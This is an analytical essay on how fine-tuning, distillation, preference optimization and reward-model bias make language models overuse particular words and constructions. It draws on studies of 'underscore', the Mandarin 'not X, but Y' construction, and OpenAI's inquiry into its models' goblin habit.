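The food images again appeared in none of the metaphors. But the examples did affect the model, since photographs fell from 79% to 32% of its metaphors for nostalgia (last column). Some of the change could be chance variation between training runs. The examples may also have taught the model to choose less obvious images without teaching it the particular images they contained.

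The tests on base models make this second explanation more plausible. Fortier and colleagues showed the model three examples, then asked for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 82% of the answers when the examples were well known, but in only 27% when they were less conventional. The other answers in that second case were spread over many images. None of the images in the examples became a favourite in either case.

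Base models also shared some top images when the prompt began like an assistant's reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, the top image was shadow for doubt and bridge for language. This supports the view that SFT reveals existing preferences.

The favourites of the base Llama model only partly match those of its fine-tuned version, however:

| Topic | Base model, assistant-style opening | After SFT with no test metaphors |
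|---|---|---|
| Time | river | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow | shadow |
| Language | bridge | map |
| Hope | light | compass |

Only two of the five agree. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model learns several associations for each topic, and that different prompts or SFT data bring out different ones. That fits the table better than the idea that SFT uncovers a single association that was already dominant.

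### Does SFT only amplify?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Another of their experiments contradicts a literal reading of this conclusion. When they repeated the sandwich example five to seven times in the training data, the model learned to compare time to a sandwich, even though the copies made up less than 1% of the dataset. They tested this only for time, so other topics could need a different number of copies.

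The number of copies also understates how often the model trained on each example. Fortier and colleagues used the model from the 14th pass through the data, so it had trained 14 times on an example that appeared once and 70–98 times on an example with five to seven copies.

The same process could produce all of these results, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each copy of an example multiplies the odds of its image, p / (1 − p), by 7.4. The starting probabilities are invented.

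| Starting probability | After one copy | After six copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 94% |

One copy makes a favourite image dominant, leaves an uncommon one uncommon and has no visible effect on a very improbable one. Six copies make all three dominant. Real training won't multiply the odds by the same amount with each copy, but the example shows that the same process can amplify an old preference and introduce a new one.

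A food image could also have become more probable without appearing in the output. Zero uses in 100 metaphors could still occur with a true rate of up to about 3%. Fortier and colleagues also sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which discards the least probable candidates, so an image with a probability of 2% might never appear. Comparing the probability of "sandwich" before and after fine-tuning would show whether a single example had any effect.

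### Why the two studies reached different results

The two studies differ most obviously in the number of examples. Tülu 3 had more than 100,000 containing "I hope it is correct", while most of the added metaphors appeared once. But Murray and colleagues found that about 220 examples about Tülu 3's identity, or 0.02% of its SFT data, were enough to make it sometimes claim that its developer, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), had also created other companies' models.

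These 220 examples probably had such a large effect because almost nothing else in the data answered similar questions. *Tulu 3* reports that the developers removed answers containing information about models or their makers. A phrase's share of the answers to similar prompts therefore matters more than its share of the whole dataset. That share was 93% for "I hope it is correct" after two-part problems. In the metaphor experiment, the sandwich was the only answer to "Write a metaphor about time", but it was one of 35 metaphor examples, and the others mostly used more conventional images.

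The base model's existing probabilities matter too. The model already strongly favoured a river over a sandwich, whereas "I hope it is correct" came after the final answer, where the main alternative was probably the end of the text.

Neither study tested a word like "underscore", which differs from both cases. It is neither tied to one kind of prompt nor very improbable in academic prose, so a modest number of examples could make it noticeably more frequent. It also appears in many kinds of answer, which makes the responsible examples harder to find and remove.

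Vocabulary can also spread beyond the prompts in the examples. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to express dislike of a particular animal. In their other outputs, words in the same style, such as "unpleasant", "annoy" and "avoid", became 1.7–2.3 times as common for Qwen models and 1.3–1.5 times as common for Llama models.

### How phrases spread between companies

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can spread words the teacher uses unusually often from one company's models to another's.

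The Tülu 3 developers kept existing answers if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written them. They used GPT-4o to write most of the missing ones and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python solutions. Deleting answers that mention a model or its developer keeps the teacher model's name out of the training data, but its vocabulary remains in the other answers. Vocabulary can also pass between models within one company, as when OpenAI reuses its own models' outputs for training.

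In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed that a model fine-tuned on another model's answers picks up that model's style. When they fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on answers by Meta's assistant and the other on answers by Google's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, although they had the same pretraining.

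Word choice accounts for much of the difference between the original assistants. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each answer, a classifier still identified which of five chat models had written it 88.9% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the intact text. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Sun and colleagues did not repeat the shuffling test on the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much of what those models learned from the assistants was vocabulary.

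Other studies suggest that sentence patterns are often a better clue to the teacher than words. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective–noun–verb. This worked 67% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 48% for word sequences. On another, word sequences did slightly better, at 52% against 48%.

These patterns can survive later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 13 public models through post-training in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. After SFT on a teacher's answers, each model's sentence patterns moved closer to the teacher's, relative to other candidate models. They remained closer than before SFT at every later checkpoint, including those after preference optimization and reinforcement learning. However, further SFT on another model's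 answers could hide the original teacher.

Two companies' models can share a phrase without one having learned it from the other. Jang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which predates Tülu 3, wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers to math problems. The phrase looks like part of a standard answer format, so both developers may have taken it from the same source.

Model-written examples can also enter the training data before post-training begins. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a midtraining data mix for OLMo 2 that includes about 230 million tokens of math problems and solutions written by GPT-4o. If a phrase is common in such data, removing it from the SFT examples may not remove the model's habit of using it.

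Milička and colleagues suspect that "a testament to the" spread through model-written examples, but the evidence so far shows only that this could have happened. A more direct test would be to delete the phrase from the model-written answers in an open SFT dataset, retrain the same base model on the edited data and count how often the phrase still appears in its output.

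## How preference optimization raises the frequency of a word

Preference optimization can make a word like "underscore" more frequent if answers with the word receive higher rewards on average than answers without it. Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect if training only weakly penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

### From a reward to a frequency

In RLHF, training tries to maximize

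average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model, usually the SFT model, gives to an answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

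Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible model for any reward r(y) in a few steps:

1. Write the objective as one sum: Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].
2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum: Σ π(y) × [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].
3. Move the reward inside the logarithm: Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
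4. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and let π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The expression in step 3 then equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − ln Z.
5. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at π = π\*.

The optimum is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model, so the formula applies to both methods.

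Now suppose that every answer containing "underscore" gets a bonus of δ, and that answers with and without the word otherwise earn the same rewards. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives

odds of the word after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

For a rare word, the odds that an answer contains it almost equal the share of answers that do, so its frequency also rises by a factor of about exp(δ/β). The preference term in the sum of doublings is therefore about 1.44 × δ/β.

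As with added fine-tuning examples, the effect on a word's frequency depends on how frequent it was at the start. A tenfold increase in the odds raises a word from 20% of answers to 71%, but raises a word that starts at 0.01% to only 0.1%. If pretraining and SFT had left a rare word half as frequent, it would also be half as frequent after preference optimization. Because the influences multiply, there is no clear way to attribute one percentage of the word's final uses to pretraining and another to raters. A word with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, and in RLHF a word that the starting model almost never writes may not become more frequent either.

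Only reward differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to every answer's reward changes nothing, because Z grows by the same factor as each answer's weight. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

### Turning raters' choices into a reward

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to choices between two answers:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

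If raters prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Using this gap as the bonus δ gives

increase in the odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for summaries. The table also includes 0.05 to show the effect of a weaker penalty.

| Share preferring the answer | Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
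|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% | −0.136 | × 0.76 | × 0.26 | × 0.07 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | × 1.2 | × 2.6 | × 6.8 |
| 54.5% | 0.180 | × 1.4 | × 6.1 | × 37 |
| 60% | 0.405 | × 2.3 | × 58 | × 3,325 |

Raters who choose one kind of answer 52.4% of the time would hardly notice their preference, but it could still make a word 2.6 or 6.8 times as common. The first three shares in the table come from an experiment by Juzek and Ward.

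### Do raters prefer the overused words?

To test whether people prefer text with the words on their Llama list, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of abstracts that differed in those words but not in subject or length. They used GPT-4o to reduce 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, then used the post-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B to generate 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They discarded abstracts outside 90–110 words. They also discarded any that contained one of the 21 focal words from their earlier study, because raters might recognize a word like "delve" as typical of AI. This left 8,710 abstracts.

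They scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its listed words and dividing by 1,000. "Nuanced" increased by 8,343%, so each use adds 8.3 points. For each source abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one. They then kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score, except for two that they replaced to match lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

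AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is official or widely used. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred overall. Excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or stopped early left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the word-rich version in 52.4% of them.

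A chi-square test gives p < 0.01 for this result, but it treats the ratings as independent, and they came from only about 200 people and 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report its estimate of 52.4% as highly significant (z = 33.2), but this test compares the estimate with zero instead of the 50% expected if raters had no preference. The z-value implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 49% to 55%. Because this interval includes 50%, the experiment is weaker evidence of a preference than the published p-values make it appear. At β = 0.1, the interval corresponds to a change in the odds between a slight fall and a ninefold rise.

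The preference also depended on which words the text contained. In pairs where the word-rich version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Yet "nuanced" had the largest increase on the Llama list, 84-fold. If Llama's raters had felt the same way, preference optimization should have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants as "delve" does. They had not planned this comparison and call for more data. If they are right, people recruited today are a poor substitute for the raters of a few years ago, who did not yet associate such words with AI.

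Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim an unfamiliar text. But the experiment excluded 187 of its 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and these may have been the people most likely to skim. A study of careful, reasonably paid readers could therefore underestimate the preference for these words.

### An earlier test with "delve"

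Juzek and Ward's first rating experiment was inconclusive. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the 21 focal words and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India, who provided 607 usable ratings of 30 pairs. The raters slightly preferred the versions without focal words, but the preference was not significant (p = 0.174).

In half of the pairs, the version with focal words used "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other version about 58% of the time in these pairs (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, close to the later result but consistent with chance (p = 0.65). The researchers separated the two groups only after noticing how many abstracts opened with "delve".

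The experiment was too small to find the effect Juzek and Ward were looking for. Even if every rating were independent, detecting a true preference of 52.4% with 80% probability would take about 3,400 ratings. They also criticize their own method of forcing words into the text. If a study has nothing to do with exceeding or outperforming, an abstract that has to include "surpasses" will be worse whether or not raters like the word. In the later experiment, they avoided this by selecting from abstracts that Llama had written without being told to include particular words.

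### Could 52.4% explain a 29-fold rise?

The formula gives the penalty at which a preference of 52.4% would by itself produce the 29-fold rise of "underscore" between Llama's base and post-trained versions:

β = 0.096 / ln 29 ≈ 0.03

That β is less than a third of Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1. With the default, raters would have to prefer answers containing "underscore" about 58% of the time.

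The required preference is smaller if other stages contributed. The 29-fold rise includes the effect of SFT. If SFT had made the word eight times as common, preference optimization would need to add only a factor of 3.6, and the preference found in the experiment would be enough at a β of about 0.075. Repeated rounds of preference optimization also compound the increase. If a developer runs four rounds at β = 0.1, each starting from the latest model, a factor of 2.6 becomes 2.6⁴, or about 46.

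Other assumptions make the calculation too generous to the preference explanation:

- The calculation gives the whole reward gap to one word, but the paired abstracts differed in many. If the gap came equally from five words, each would have a bonus of 0.019, and its odds would rise by only a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1.
- The versions could also differ in sentence structure or in which findings they mentioned. Juzek and Ward saw no clear pattern of this kind when they read the pairs, but could not rule it out.
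- They chose the most extreme pairs from hundreds of abstracts. Two ordinary answers to the same prompt would usually differ less in these words.
- The experiment did not test "underscore" as the model most often uses it, since "underscores" was one of the 21 focal words they had excluded.

The formula also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. In practice, a word's frequency may rise by more than the formula predicts if the reward model overstates the raters' preference for it, or by less if training stops early.

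The calculation shows that a barely noticeable preference could make a word several times as common, but not that this happened to "underscore". Juzek and Ward cite a related study, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), as finding that subtle preferences for formatting features such as bold text and emoji can cause large changes in a model's behaviour. The study found biases towards such features in human raters, GPT-4 and open preference models.

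### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

A sentence pattern is easier to test than a single word, because researchers can reorder a sentence without changing its content. *Not X, but When* does this with the Mandarin construction 不是 X，而是 Y ("not X, but Y") and also tracks the construction through preference data and training checkpoints.

The study compared five commercial models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts with human texts of four similar kinds, such as general question answering and writing.

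| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 times |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 times |
| Human texts | 0.94 | |

The human rate is based on only 38 uses, so its sampling error is roughly a third in either direction, too little to explain even the smallest gap. The people were also answering different prompts.

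A high rate need not be a fault, because people use the construction to correct misunderstandings. The study therefore assessed whether each use had a purpose. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded a CPU without success. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the same sentence rejects an idea that no one held. The study calls a use substantive if the context gives a reason to reject X and the correction adds something new. A use is optional if it is correct but unneeded, and defective if, for example, it is false or attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it.

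| Type of use | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses, and the researchers then audited the labels. Two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed on 77 of 100 cases, so the boundary between the types is not sharp. The human sample is also small, and its labels, which also came from a model, did not receive the same audit. Still, at least half of the models' uses seem unnecessary, and these are the uses a reward for the form itself would encourage.

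### Do evaluators reward the form or its purpose?

The study edited the language models' answers and scored both versions with five open reward models. One edit changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which keeps the content but reverses the order. Where the construction was optional, three of the reward models scored the original order higher in 68–77% of comparisons, excluding ties.

To check whether the original answers were simply better written, the study had another model rate both versions on up to 24 aspects of quality and kept only the pairs with identical ratings on all of them. These pairs include both substantive and optional uses.

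| Reward model | Original order scored higher | "Y, not X" scored higher | Tie | Original's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 | 10 | 11 | 78% |
| Skywork | 30 | 11 | 26 | 73% |
| OffsetBias | 38 | 14 | 5 | 73% |
| ArmoRM | 24 | 20 | 13 | 55% |
| InternLM2 | 16 | 28 | 23 | 36% |

This test is cleaner than Juzek and Ward's because the two versions contain the same statements. The results also differ between reward models, so training with FsfairX would tend to encourage the construction, while training with InternLM2 would tend to favour the other order.

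These percentages can't go into the formula as the raters' 52.4% did. A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, so a share of 78% shows how consistently it ranks pairs in one order, not how far apart their scores are. The bonus δ is the average difference between the scores, in the same units as the rewards used in training.

Two language models also served as judges, and each saw every pair in both orders. The study converted their verdicts to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and higher values favour the original. The next table shows the average scores for corrections that the context did not call for.

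| Original compared with | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Only Y, without the rejected X | 0.630 | 0.519 |
| "Y, not X" | 0.563 | 0.517 |

Neither judge's preference was detectably stronger when the correction had a purpose. In a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, for example, one sentence rejected the idea, which nobody had suggested, that the title was merely about finally winning. A judge called it "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". Developers who use such judges to label preference data could therefore reward the construction even where it serves no purpose.

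### Chosen and rejected answers

DPO has no reward model to examine, but its training pairs are often public. For each pair, it minimizes

−ln σ(β ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If a word is equally common in chosen and rejected answers, these changes should largely cancel. A word has to be more common on the chosen side for the pairs to favour it directly.

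*Not X, but When* counted answers with the Mandarin construction in the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

| | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 271,958 | 376,910 |
| Chosen answers with the construction | 86 | 253 |
| Rejected answers with the construction | 75 | 200 |
| Difference | +14.7% | +26.5% |

Both differences are in the expected direction, but the counts are small because little of the data is in Chinese. A split of 86 to 75 could easily occur by chance. The split of 253 to 200 is less likely to be chance, but adjusting for the length of the answers and their share of Chinese text removes most of the difference. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.947 for Tülu 3 and 1.040 for OLMo 2. Both 95% intervals include 1, the value it would have if the construction made no difference to which answer was chosen. The datasets are not independent either, because almost all of Tülu 3's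 prompts also appear in OLMo 2's data.

Such counts are hard to use because, under the formula, a difference too small to detect in hundreds of thousands of pairs could still have a large effect in training. The interval for Tülu 3's odds ratio runs from 0.673 to 1.332. In a recipe with β = 0.1, raising these endpoints to the tenth power gives anything from a 98% fall to an 18-fold rise.

The construction became more frequent during training. On prompts that both checkpoints answered, its rate rose from base to SFT in all five model families tested, by between 0.015 and 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters. From SFT to DPO, it rose by 0.154 for Tülu 3 and 0.124 for OLMo 2. These changes are small compared with the rates of the commercial models, which range from 1.10 to 3.13 on the same measure.

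OLMo 2's increase from base to SFT also depends on including answers that were cut off at the length limit. Without them, the rate falls. *Not X, but When* describes its evidence on training as observational and does not name a stage or dataset as the cause. It proposes an experiment that would start each run from the same SFT model, change only the construction in the preference pairs, and use several random seeds.

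### Adding preference pairs

*Answering in the User's Variety* reports an experiment of this kind with dialect features. The researchers repeated DPO on OLMo 2 1B with added pairs in which the chosen answer was the rejected one rewritten in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They then measured how closely the model matched users' dialects, including features absent from the added pairs.

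Adding 1,000, 5,000 or even 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) had no detectable effect on those untrained features. With 60,000 pairs (33%), matching increased in all four training runs, by 0.090 in one but only 0.023–0.030 in the other three, on a scale where 1 would mean that the answers varied as much as the users' requests. The model also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

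The high dose seems to contradict the idea that slight preferences have large effects, but a low starting frequency may explain why so many pairs were needed. After SFT, the larger model, OLMo 2 7B, used almost no features of African American English unless a user asked for them, and multiplying a frequency near zero by ten leaves it near zero. "Underscore" starts at a higher frequency in academic prose, so fewer pairs might be enough. Nobody has run the experiment with such a word. A single run could be misleading, because one run here could have given a result three or four times as large as another.

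The same study uses a method that could measure the bonus for a word in a finished model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

r(y) = β ln[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + a constant for the prompt

A researcher can take two answers that differ only in "underscore" and "show", calculate how much DPO changed the log-probability of each, and subtract. The constant shared by both answers cancels, leaving the bonus that DPO in effect gave to "underscore" over "show" in that context. Applied to dialects, this method showed that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten pipelines tested, even though the models' answers looked almost uniformly standard.

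That result holds only after adjusting for how probable each answer was before DPO. In OLMo 2 32B, DPO generally made improbable answers more probable, and the unadjusted comparison had the opposite sign. *Answering in the User's Variety* therefore treats the difference as a description of the update rather than as the true reward. A test of "underscore" would need the same adjustment, with many pairs of words that were equally probable before DPO.

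### How pretraining enters the reward

The formula separates the starting model from the reward, but the reward reflects pretraining as well as human preferences. A reward model is itself a language model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers often initialize it from the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single score. It therefore already has associations from pretraining before its training on preference pairs begins.

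In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten open reward models score common words higher. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. More common words tended to score higher. Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a control for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models scored common words significantly higher.

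| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains much of the effect in the first question but not in the third. Christian and colleagues suggest that the frequencies a base model learned in pretraining may carry over into the reward model built from it.

A general preference for common words can't explain "delve" or "underscore", since both are rare in ordinary English. Such a preference should favour "show" over "underscore". If pretraining affects these words, the effect would have to come from what is common in a particular context, such as the last sentence of an abstract. One-word answers to questions about the best thing ever don't test for that.

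The base model also affects which words a reward model scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

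To rule out differences in the preference data, the team trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stabilized about a third of the way through without closing. When the team compared datasets of different sizes, the gap largely disappeared at roughly 100,000 pairs. Even with that many pairs, both models still differed from a third built on Alibaba's Qwen.

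These reward models started from the companies' instruction-tuned versions, so some of the inherited preferences could come from earlier post-training. But the pretrained models show a matching pattern, which makes pretraining the more likely source. An increase in a word like "underscore" at the preference stage may therefore not reflect what raters liked. Two developers could use the same raters, preference pairs and SFT model and still get different frequencies because they built their reward models on different base models.

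Reward models can add other preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and that their preferences on jargon and vague language differed from people's in more than half of cases. Jargon is the closest of these surface features to word choice. The study's remedy is to add training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected, which could also work for an overused word.

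### A preference for familiar text

Raters may bring a preference for familiar text to the data as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental reason why models' answers become less varied after preference training. Its effect follows from the same formula. Suppose the starting model's probability for an answer is a good measure of how familiar it seems, and raters reward familiarity with a weight of α:

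r(y) = other qualities + α ln π_ref(y)

The optimum then becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(other qualities / β)

The starting probability now counts twice, through the penalty and through the reward. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, its exponent is 1.5, which has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature to about 0.67. Typicality bias therefore makes phrases that are already likely in a given context more frequent and unusual ones rarer. It could make "underscore" more frequent after "These findings" only if the SFT model already tends to produce it there.

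Automated judges show a similar preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why model judges favour answers by models from their own family. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to tokens in these answers as to tokens in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family preference by 61%. The study does not establish that predictability causes the preference, since an answer that is predictable to a judge may also resemble the judge's own writing in other ways.

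*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but hardly changed their preference for predictable text when judging, so there is little sign that the bias reinforces itself. A fixed bias can still affect every round of training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model that favours the style of its base model may inflate the rewards of a model built on the same base, whatever the quality of its answers. The study adds that style is too entangled with content for a simple correction to remove the bias.

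To measure how much of a word's rise comes from the reward model's own pretraining, researchers could train two reward models from different base models on the same preference pairs, use each to train a copy of the same SFT model, and count the word in each copy's answers. Any consistent difference across repeated runs would come from the reward models' base models, because the raters' choices would be the same.

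## Two attempts to trace a habit to its source: goblins and em dashes

When OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, it could search its own chat traffic, reward scores and training data. The writers who have tried to explain models' em dash habit are outside the AI companies, so they can count dashes in model output but have to guess what the models trained on.

### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

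Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In a user thread called *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one person quoted ChatGPT as writing "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause.

OpenAI first counted these words in November 2025, when it checked for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise makes it unlikely that people had just started to notice an old habit. Longer answers don't explain it either, because they would have raised both words by about the same proportion. But comparing two releases couldn't show which training stage caused the rise.

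The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the mentions were concentrated among those who had chosen "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its rate per response, relative to the rest of ChatGPT, was

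(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. For the same reason, the word's overall frequency in the pretraining corpus can't explain why one personality used it so much more than the others.

A narrower pretraining explanation survives. If the corpus associates goblins with playful, nerdy writing, the system prompt could bring them out without any help from a reward. The change between model versions counts against this. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports these changes in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

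| Personality | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | +5.3 |
| Quirky | +737% | +3.1 |
| Friendly | +265% | +1.9 |
| Default | +64% | +0.7 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | negative |

Unless the Nerdy prompt or its users changed a great deal between the two versions, the prompt alone can't account for a 40-fold rise. The model must have started to respond to it differently.

### The reward for a nerdy style

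OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Differences in topic can't easily explain this, since the outputs answered the same task. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the inquiry that the cause was a reward rather than the system prompt.

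This is still a correlation. Answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again would test whether the word itself raised the reward.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets, so 76.2% could be 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. A split at least as uneven as the first would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second almost never would. OpenAI doesn't give the average difference in score or the strength of the penalty either, so outsiders can't calculate the growth factor exp(δ/β) and compare it with the rise in mentions.

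The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of them during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This suggests that the reward had made creature words more probable in general, not only when the prompt was present. Another reward that acted in both conditions would produce the same pattern, although the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out in the audit.

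The figures from real traffic fit this account less well. Mentions rose by 0.7 doublings under the default personality, compared with 5.3 under Nerdy, and they fell under two personalities. These results don't strictly contradict the training results, because training samples and real conversations have different prompts, and the traffic figures compare two releases rather than two points in one training run. But OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, and the habit may have spread less evenly in use than in the training samples.

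### How a reward turns into fine-tuning data

OpenAI attributes the further spread to a feedback loop. A reward for playful style favours some answers that happen to contain "goblin", so the model produces more of them. Developers then reuse the model's answers as SFT examples, which makes the word even more likely.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. That rules out the Nerdy prompt as the immediate cause and makes it plausible that the habit came through the SFT data. However, OpenAI doesn't report what share of that data contained the words, or whether the share was higher than for earlier models.

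The loop makes it harder to assign overuse to a stage. In this invented example, the second model trains on answers from the first:

| Checkpoint | First model (opm) | Second model (opm) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 |
| After SFT | 1 | 8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 8 | 16 |

Counting by checkpoint would attribute three of the second model's four doublings to SFT and only one to the reward. Those counts would be correct, but the reward in the first model is the only reason the SFT examples contain the word so often. Removing the reward only from the second model's training would leave that model at about 8 opm. A researcher who saw this small effect might wrongly conclude that the reward had never mattered much.

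### What OpenAI's account leaves open

All of OpenAI's published figures are relative, so they don't show how often users saw the word "goblin". If Nerdy responses averaged at most one mention each, the rest averaged at most about one per 78 responses, and the true rate could be far lower. A 175% rise could take a word from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4 to 11 per thousand, and only the second would be likely to annoy many people.

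The more serious omission is that OpenAI doesn't report training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it. Its fixes don't replace this comparison, because it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together. If a later model stopped mentioning goblins, either change could be the cause.

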